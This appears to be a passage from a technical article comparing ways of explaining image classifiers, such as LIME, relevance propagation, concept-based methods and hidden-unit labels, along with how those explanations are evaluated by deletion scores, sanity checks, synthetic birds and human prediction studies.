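In ResNet-50's last layer, a channel's relevance is $w_{c,k}h_k$, which requires no choice of rule. Below that layer, relevance depends on the rule. If two inputs contribute +5 and −4.9 to a unit with a relevance of 1, the basic rule gives them +50 and −49. A common variant, the z⁺ rule, divides relevance only among positive contributions and gives them 1 and 0. Other variants add a small constant to the denominator. Achtibat and colleagues follow the current recommendation to use different rules in different parts of a network. This makes the maps more stable but adds another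 choice that affects the result.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, provide some evidence of how much this matters. They checked how often a map's highest point fell on the labelled object in 752 ImageNet photographs. With the z⁺ rule, the highest point fell on the object 85.5% of the time for VGG16 but only 54.3% for ResNet-50. With Grad-CAM, it did so about 95% of the time for both networks. ResNet-50 therefore probably uses the object, and the z⁺ rule seems poorly suited to its architecture.

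Their own method changes the unit of explanation from one channel to the activations of all channels at one position, which they treat as a single vector. To divide a vector $v$ among the vectors below it, they measure how far each contribution $\hat v_i$ points in the same direction as $v$:

$$\mu_i=\frac{\hat v_i\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

If $v=(3,4)$ is the sum of the contributions (3, 0) and (0, 4), their shares are 9/25 and 16/25. The shares always add up to 1. The method works upwards from the pixels and gives every vector a map of the pixels that produced it. Kim and colleagues call this map the vector's instance-specific effective receptive field, or iERF.

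They prefer whole vectors because there is no single correct way to add up the scores for separate channels. Suppose one position has channel scores of 1 and −1 and another has 0.4 and 0.4. The second has the higher total if the signs are kept (0.8 against 0), but the first does if the signs are ignored (2 against 0.8).

The method is only slightly better than competing methods at showing which regions matter. Kim and colleagues blacked out 200 random pixels at a time and correlated the drop in the logit with the pixels' total score. The correlations were low even for the best version of their method, at 0.206 on VGG16 and 0.142 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.199 and 0.135 for the best competing method.

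### When the active position isn't the source

The iERF maps are more useful in vision transformers, where self-attention can make a feature most active at a patch unrelated to its meaning. Kim and colleagues found such features in sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's vision transformer. One feature, which they named "despair", was most active on an irrelevant patch of background, while its iERF map marked spilled pills. Another was active at seemingly arbitrary places, but its maps marked three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in the next, and the digit 3 on a ball in another.

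To test the maps, researchers started with a blank picture and restored patches in order of importance, recording how quickly the feature's activation returned. The iERF order generally worked better than restoring the most active patches first. This test evaluates the explanation of a hidden feature without relying on where people think the evidence should be.

Kim and colleagues also link features across layers in a graph. In one case, a network labelled a photograph of a tiger cat "boxer". The graph traced boxer-like features to the upper part of the photograph and striped feline features to the lower part. Running LIME once for each class might have separated the same two regions, but it wouldn't have identified stripes as a feature of the lower one.

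However, the graph describes an approximation of the network, in which a combination of a few typical vectors, found by clustering, replaces each original vector. In the ResNet-50 layers tested, the average error was between 37% and 69% of the original vector's length. A route through the graph is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to test by ablation than as a record of what the network computed.

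### Starting from named concepts

With CRP, a person has to name the channels, whereas *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with the names. A language model lists visual attributes of each class, such as "floppy ears" for golden retrievers, and a segmentation model outlines them in photographs. ConEx keeps attributes that appear often enough and cover enough of the object. For each one, it averages the network's activations over 100 outlined regions that show the attribute, then subtracts the average over 100 regions that show other concepts. The difference is a direction in the network's activation space.

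To explain a prediction, ConEx maps where the photograph's activations match each concept's direction and multiplies each map by an LRP map for the class. It then blacks out each concept's region in turn and records how much the class probability falls. This step resembles LIME, but hides one named region at a time. The final map is the sum of the concept maps, each weighted by its drop in probability.

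For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Elisha and colleagues report the following scores for restoring or deleting pixels in order of importance.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.11 | 8.49 |
| Integrated Iterated Attributions, the best competitor | 58.03 | 9.53 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 12.74 |
| SHAP | 47.03 | 15.48 |

ConEx's lead over the best competitor is small, but even matching an ordinary map would be a good result, because ConEx also identifies the concepts. In a separate study, 58 people saw a highlighted concept in a photograph and chose the matching explanation from five. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% with two earlier concept methods. The study measured whether the concepts are recognisable and distinct, not whether people understand the classifier better.

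ConEx is poorly suited to finding spurious features because its language model lists attributes of the class and its filter favours concepts that lie on the object. For the classifier that recognised wolves by snow, the list would probably contain ears, fur and muzzle, and the explanation would divide the credit among them. Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage that their maps exclude spurious correlations, but it is a disadvantage if the classifier relies on one. ConEx also can't yet produce localised maps for vision transformers.

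In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) take about 500 photographs that a network assigns to one class, weight the activations at each position by their contribution to that class, and break the result down into four typical patterns. They illustrate each pattern with a crop from the dataset instead of naming it from a fixed list.

To test these explanations, they chose four crops for each class that the network did not assign to that class, and joined them into one picture. ResNet-50 assigned the joined picture to the intended class for 911 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For example, it labelled four crops "jack-o'-lantern", "volleyball", "volleyball" and "horizontal bar", but labelled the combination "basketball" with 96% confidence. With only two of these crops, showing a numbered jersey and feet on a hall floor, its confidence was still 87%,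 which suggests that the network can recognise basketball without a ball. The method explains a class as a whole, so it doesn't show which of the four patterns determined the label of a particular photograph.

### Running LIME on the hidden units

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to run LIME on the hidden units, as Wong and colleagues did. This requires no propagation rule or list of concepts. The resulting map shows which superpixels keep a unit active.

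Mapping all 2,048 last-layer units of ResNet-50 separately, with 1,000 masked copies per explanation, would take about two million passes through the network. At the 4.4 seconds that Lindl and colleagues measured for one LIME explanation, that is about two and a half hours per photograph.

But one set of 1,000 copies can serve all the units. The researcher stores the 2,048 activations for each copy in a table $H$. Let $Z$ be the table of visible and hidden superpixels, with an extra column of ones for the constant, and let $\Pi$ contain the copies' weights. Ridge regression then gives the coefficients for all units at once:

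$$V=\big(Z^{\top}\Pi Z+\lambda D\big)^{-1}Z^{\top}\Pi\,H .$$

Here $D$ is the identity matrix with the entry for the constant set to zero, because LIME doesn't penalise the constant. With 60 superpixels, multiplying by $H$ takes about 125 million steps, roughly 3% of the arithmetic in a single pass through ResNet-50. The total computation is therefore almost the same as for one ordinary LIME map.

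CRP still needs less computation than LIME for a short explanation. One backward pass gives every channel's total relevance, and each channel's map takes one more, so an explanation with five channels needs about six passes. If CRP had to map all 2,048 units, LIME's 1,000 forward passes might well be faster.

Since the units' maps add up to the logit's map, a short explanation can also show what it omits. It could present the five units with the largest contributions $w_{c,k}h_k$, each with a description and a map multiplied by its readout weight. A sixth map, the logit's map minus those five, would show how much of the evidence comes from the other 2,043 units.

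LIME applied to hidden units still depends on the superpixels, the replacement colour and partly hidden photographs. It also needs access to the units' activations, so it is no longer a black-box method.

In their patch-restoring experiment, Kim and colleagues also produced maps with KernelSHAP, which, like LIME, fits a weighted sum to masked copies of the image. A version of LRP for transformers ordered the patches best, integrated gradients came a close second, and KernelSHAP did worse than both. This is a reason to prefer propagation when the network allows it, at least for transformers.

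LIME on units and CRP both depend on units having meanings people can read. A map can help with a polysemantic unit because it shows which part of the photograph activated the unit. If a unit responds to cats and to car bodies and its map marks a cat, the relevant meaning is fairly clear. The map doesn't help when both meanings fit the same region. If a unit responds to both red and stripes, for example, a map that marks a red-striped shirt doesn't show which one mattered.

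## How should the two kinds of explanation be scored against each other?

Researchers score LIME maps, rules and unit labels in different ways, and most of the scores make sense for only one kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Score | What the score compares | Perfect value | Uninformative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME map | Deletion and insertion | The ranking of regions with the change in the class's probability as regions disappear or return | Depends on the photograph | Whatever a random order gives |
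| LIME's weighted sum | Local fit ($R^2$) | Fitted and actual outputs on masked copies of one photograph | 1 | 0 |
| LIME map | Stability | Maps of one photograph from different random copies | 1 | 0 |
| Rules | Fidelity | The rules' class and the network's class on new photographs | 100% | Share of the network's most common answer |
| Unit label | Overlap (IoU) | The area where the unit is active and the area that people labelled | 1 | Near 0 |
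| Unit label | Simulation | The activation predicted from the label and the actual activation | 1 | 0 |

An $R^2$ of 0.8 is not equivalent to a fidelity of 80%. If a network classifies 80% of photographs as "street", a rule that always returns "street" has a fidelity of 80%, while a weighted sum that always returns the average output has an $R^2$ of 0. Rules like ERIC's also have an advantage, because they use unit activations computed by the network and replace only its last layers, while LIME's sum has to predict the output from a list of visible superpixels.

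### A deletion test worked by hand

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion and insertion scores partly because comparing a map with a hand-drawn outline of the object penalises the map for correctly marking background that the network uses.

The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class's probability as pixels are removed in order of importance, so a low score is good. The insertion score is the same area as pixels are restored in that order to a blurred copy of the photograph, so a high score is good.

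Suppose a photograph of a northern flicker has three equal-sized regions: the head, the breast and the grass. The network relies on the head and the green of the grass, and slightly on the breast. LIME with mean-colour replacement leaves the grass green, so it ranks the regions head, breast, grass. A map built from hidden units, one of which responds to green, ranks them head, grass, breast. The table shows the flicker probability as regions are removed.

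| Replacement in the test | Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | All three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region's mean colour | LIME's | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Region's mean colour | Hidden units' | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Sand colour | LIME's | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Sand colour | Hidden units' | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

The area in the top row is (0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4/2)/3 = 0.52. LIME wins when the test uses LIME's own replacement and loses when it uses sand, although the network and both maps are the same. If LIME had used sand colour for its masked copies, it would have ranked the grass second as well. The test therefore partly measures whether a map was made with the same replacement that the test uses.

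*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden superpixels and found that filling each one with its own mean colour hid less information from the classifier than using any of the single colours tested. The difference grew as the superpixels became smaller and more uniform.

### Deletion scores on real networks

Petsiuk and colleagues used the two scores to compare LIME with their black-box method, RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the network's output. They also tested Grad-CAM and a sliding window that hides one square at a time.

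| Method | ResNet-50: deletion | ResNet-50: insertion | VGG16: deletion | VGG16: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

LIME comes second in every column, behind RISE and narrowly ahead of Grad-CAM. RISE's lead on deletion is suspect, because RISE dims pixels to zero to make its maps and the deletion test also sets pixels to zero. Its lead on insertion is better evidence, since the insertion test starts from a blurred photograph. But RISE used 8,000 masks for ResNet-50 and 4,000 for VGG16, while LIME used 1,000.

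Petsiuk and colleagues chose the blur because a region pasted onto a plain canvas can look like something else, such as an oval piece that may look like a balloon. They didn't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Scores from different studies can't be compared even when the method and dataset are the same. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reported an insertion score of 0.34 for LIME on ImageNet, about half of what Petsiuk and colleagues found. It measured accuracy instead of the class's probability and averaged over 100 pictures. Within that benchmark, the ranking also depended on the test, with LIME beating integrated gradients on insertion (0.34 against 0.27) but losing on deletion (0.051 against 0.029, where lower is better).

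Such disagreements arise partly because almost any damage to a picture lowers the class's probability. In Telnoff and colleagues' document experiment, quickshift superpixels had the second-best deletion score and the worst insertion score. Ragged black fragments probably ruined the prediction regardless of which regions were removed first. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the drop in probability in such tests both to lost information and to isolated pixels that make the picture unlike the training data.

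Filling the gaps more realistically helps but doesn't remove every problem. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used a simple inpainting algorithm and found that integrated gradients produced by far the steepest initial drop in the network's output, which then levelled off. It attributes the early drop partly to an adversarial effect, in which changing a few pixels fooled the network without removing what it normally uses. A deletion score is therefore easier to trust if the researcher also reports the score for deleting in random order and repeats the test with another way of filling the gaps.

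According to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, researchers often compare a new variant only with standard LIME and choose metrics that confirm the improvement they set out to make.

### Does the map change when the network does?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that require no masking. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the pixels. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change. The other trains a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels until it matches over 95% of those labels, which it can do only by memorising them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

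Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. On a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of an Inception network had been given random weights. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, so features of the picture remain visible in the map. But the rank correlation with the original map, counting positive and negative scores separately, fell to about zero almost immediately, a change that someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed.

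Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME. LIME uses only the network's outputs, so randomizing the weights should change its coefficients. But it usually displays the five highest-scoring superpixels, whatever their scores, and superpixel borders follow the objects in the photograph. LIME would therefore produce a map with five neat regions even for a network with random weights, and some of those regions might well cover the bird.

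LIME could also appear to pass because it is noisy. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME's maps often change when only the random seed does. For the scanned documents, runs with quickshift superpixels on the same network already differed so much that randomizing the weights might hardly increase the difference. The test therefore needs repeated runs on the trained network as a baseline.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the pictures used. Its test pictures contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another the digit. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. In a photograph with one central object, by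 contrast, a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps because most of the edges belong to that object.

The original result still has some support. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified changed when the network's weights were randomized. But passing this test shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it marks the right region.

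### Predicting a unit from its label

A hidden unit's label can be used to predict how strongly the unit will respond to new photographs, and simulation tests those predictions. Oikarinen and Weng use SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with phrases, in place of a person who has read the label. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, SigLIP estimates the probability that the labelled concept is present. The score reported earlier is the correlation between these estimates and the unit's real activations.

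They also have a stricter version, called ablation scoring, which measures whether the predicted activation would do the unit's job. It replaces the unit's activation with the prediction, suitably rescaled, runs the rest of the network and records the change in the loss $L$:

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\sum_x |L_{\text{predicted}}(x)-L_{\text{real}}(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\text{mean}}(x)-L_{\text{real}}(x)|}.$$

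A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the unit's mean scores 0. For the last stage of ResNet-50, the weighted sums averaged 0.073, CLIP-Dissect 0.022, Network Dissection 0.017 and MILAN 0.014. So even the best descriptions remove only about 7% of the disturbance caused by replacing a unit with its mean.

The comparison may favour the weighted sums, because Oikarinen and Weng used one version of SigLIP to find them and another as the simulator. The weighted sums still had higher correlation scores in a check that used a simulator from a different family of models.

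### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng wrote *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* because researchers were scoring unit labels in many different ways. Their framework reduces each evaluation to a metric that compares two lists. One list gives the unit's activation on each picture, and the other records whether the concept is present in that picture.

In their example, a unit is active on pets and the dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label acts as a prediction of when the unit is active. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the label, and precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit.

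| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only IoU picks out the right label.

They turned this into two sanity checks. The *missing labels test* randomly deletes about half of the positive entries from a concept's correct list, which makes the concept too narrow. The *extra labels test* about doubles the number of positive entries by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often some of the 18 metrics did so on units from real vision and language models.

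| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | No |
| Correlation, half the pictures from the unit's top activations | 88% | 60% | No |

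AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen picture with the concept ranks above one without it. Here, it is the chance that an active picture ranks above an inactive one. The only measures that passed were correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one picture in 1,000 and a unit detects it perfectly. Deleting half of the concept's labels lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5, but it lowers accuracy by 0.0005, which is below the test's 0.001 threshold for a change.

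These results affect several scores from earlier sections. People who judge whether a label fits the pictures that most activate a unit are measuring recall, so their approval can't reveal that the label is too broad. Methods that generate pictures of a label can't reveal that it is too narrow, because they don't show what else activates the unit. That helps explain why LINE's labels did so well on the *CoSy* benchmark but barely predicted activations on real photographs.

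Passing the two checks is a minimum requirement. A separate experiment in the framework's paper tested whether metrics gave correct labels higher scores than wrong ones on units with known meanings, such as output units. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored highest at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for recall. Hidden units rarely have such clear meanings, so the differences between metrics might be smaller there.

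### Birds with removable parts

A shared test for maps and units needs a fact that both can be checked against. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds whose beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings can each be removed. There are 50 species, each with its own combination of parts. Half of the training pictures had a random number of parts removed, so the network was trained on birds with missing parts. Removing a part this way avoids having to choose a replacement colour.

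The drop in the logit when a part is removed serves as the true importance of that part. To compare different kinds of explanation, Hesse and colleagues use what they call an interface function, which converts each explanation into a list of important parts and, where possible, a score for each part.

*Completeness* combines several checks. For example, keeping only the parts marked as important should preserve the answer, removing them should change it, and the explanation shouldn't mark irrelevant parts. *Correctness* is based on the rank correlation between the parts' scores and their true importance, rescaled so that 0.5 means no relationship.

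| Method | Completeness: VGG16 | Completeness: ResNet-50 | Completeness: vision transformer | Correctness: VGG16 | Correctness: ResNet-50 | Correctness: vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 | not defined | not defined | not defined |
| Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

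LIME is about as good as integrated gradients at finding the parts that matter, but its published overall score is only about 0.3 because it received zeros for correctness and for contrastivity (whether maps for different species mark different parts). It received these zeros because Hesse and colleagues treated its map as a yes-or-no picture of important regions, which gives no score per part, not because it was measured and failed. LIME does compute a coefficient for every superpixel, which a different interface function could have used.

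The other methods score low on correctness. The 0.59 for integrated gradients on ResNet-50 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.18, and the best score in the table, 0.79, corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. The methods are much better at finding important parts than at ranking them.

The interface function therefore influences the result. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) gives an example in which the beak scores 488 and the eyes score 74, so whether the eyes count as important depends on the threshold. The original framework by Hesse and colleagues can set this threshold automatically to balance completeness against marking too much as important.

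None of the 24 tested combinations of network and method used a list of labelled hidden units as the explanation. Such a list could be included by summing the contributions $w_{c,k}h_k$ of all units whose labels name the same part. But a unit labelled "red" would be hard to assign to one part, because it might respond to both the beak and the tail. Scoring by parts therefore still favours explanations that consist of regions.

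### What people can predict, and what they prefer

People can use any explanation to try to predict the network's behaviour. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for studies of how well they do so. The studies described earlier, by Borowski and colleagues on hidden units and by Achtibat and colleagues on the black border, didn't test LIME, so they can't show how it compares with hidden-unit explanations.

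Prediction studies also need a group that sees no explanation. In Zimmermann and colleagues' test with partly covered photographs, people without reference pictures did almost as well as those who had them.

Asking people which explanation they like is easier, but it measures something else. Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, trained a network to identify which of 85 types of LEGO brick appear in a photograph. Ten participants each saw ten photographs, each with a LIME map and a Grad-CAM map, and chose the map that made them trust the network more. They didn't know which method had produced which map. On average, 80% chose Grad-CAM.

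This result concerns trust. Participants couldn't judge whether a map was faithful to the network's prediction, because Cian and colleagues hid the prediction to keep its correctness from influencing the choice. The displays also differed, with a smooth heatmap for Grad-CAM and up to 40 separate superpixels for LIME.

It isn't clear that the network deserved trust, either. It was right on 84.7% of its yes-or-no decisions about whether a type of brick was present, but each photograph shows at most ten of the 85 types, so a program that always answered "absent" would be right on at least 88%. This comparison is a little harsh, because the training penalised missed bricks more than false alarms. Still, an explanation that made people more cautious might have served them better. Cian and colleagues describe their evaluation as qualitative and not formal, and they recommend using the two methods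 together.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

A fair test would start with two ResNet-50s trained to recognise birds. The "grass network" is trained on photographs in which every flicker stands on grass and no other bird does. The control network is trained on photographs in which grass is equally common behind every species. Before generating any explanations, the researcher would replace the backgrounds of new photographs to confirm that grass changes the grass network's predictions but not the control's. The planted triggers described earlier also provide features that a network is known to use.

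Both explanations should then cover the same photographs and the same target, the flicker logit minus the logit of its main rival. LIME explains this difference directly. For hidden units, the researcher ranks the last-layer channels by their contribution to the difference, $(w_{a,k}-w_{b,k})h_k$, and labels them. Sarpong and Commey note that studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. The researcher should therefore fix and report the segmentation, the replacement, the number of masked copies and the labelling method before seeing any results.

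Equal effort means participants see either five superpixels or five units, with the same practice and time limit. Time spent viewing example pictures of a unit counts towards the limit. If someone has to label the units by hand beforehand, an equally skilled person should spend as long preparing the LIME explanations, for instance by comparing maps across many photographs. A third group sees both explanations, and a fourth sees only the photograph and the network's answer.

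Each participant then predicts whether specific changes to the photograph would lower the logit difference by more than a set amount. Suppose LIME's map marks the flicker's head and gives the grass a score near zero, while the list of units includes "green", "red" and "dots".

| Change to the photograph | Prediction from LIME's map | Prediction from the list of units |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the grass with sand | Little change | Large drop |
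| Paint the red stripe on the head black | Unclear, since the map doesn't separate colour from shape | Drop |
| Hide the head behind a leaf | Large drop | Unclear, since the list gives no locations |
| Turn the grass brown but keep its texture | Little change | Large drop |

If LIME used mean-colour replacement, its prediction for sand may be wrong because the masked copies stayed green. The list of units may be wrong about brown grass if another channel also responds to the texture and the network needs only one of the two. The changes should be realistic edits, because reusing LIME's replacement colour or setting units to zero would favour one explanation. About half of the correct answers should be "large drop", so that people can't score well by always giving the same answer.

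The main result is each group's accuracy minus that of the group without explanations. The researcher should report it separately for the grass network and the control, because an explanation that makes people blame the grass every time would score very well on the grass network alone. Each group needs about 350 independent answers to detect a difference between 60% and 70% correct at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, whereas the LEGO study collected 100 in total. The number needed rises if each person answers several questions.

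Grass occupies a specific part of the photograph, which suits LIME, and has a familiar name, which suits unit labels. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with a slight tint over the whole photograph, with a texture that has no common name, and with a feature whose absence affects the classification.
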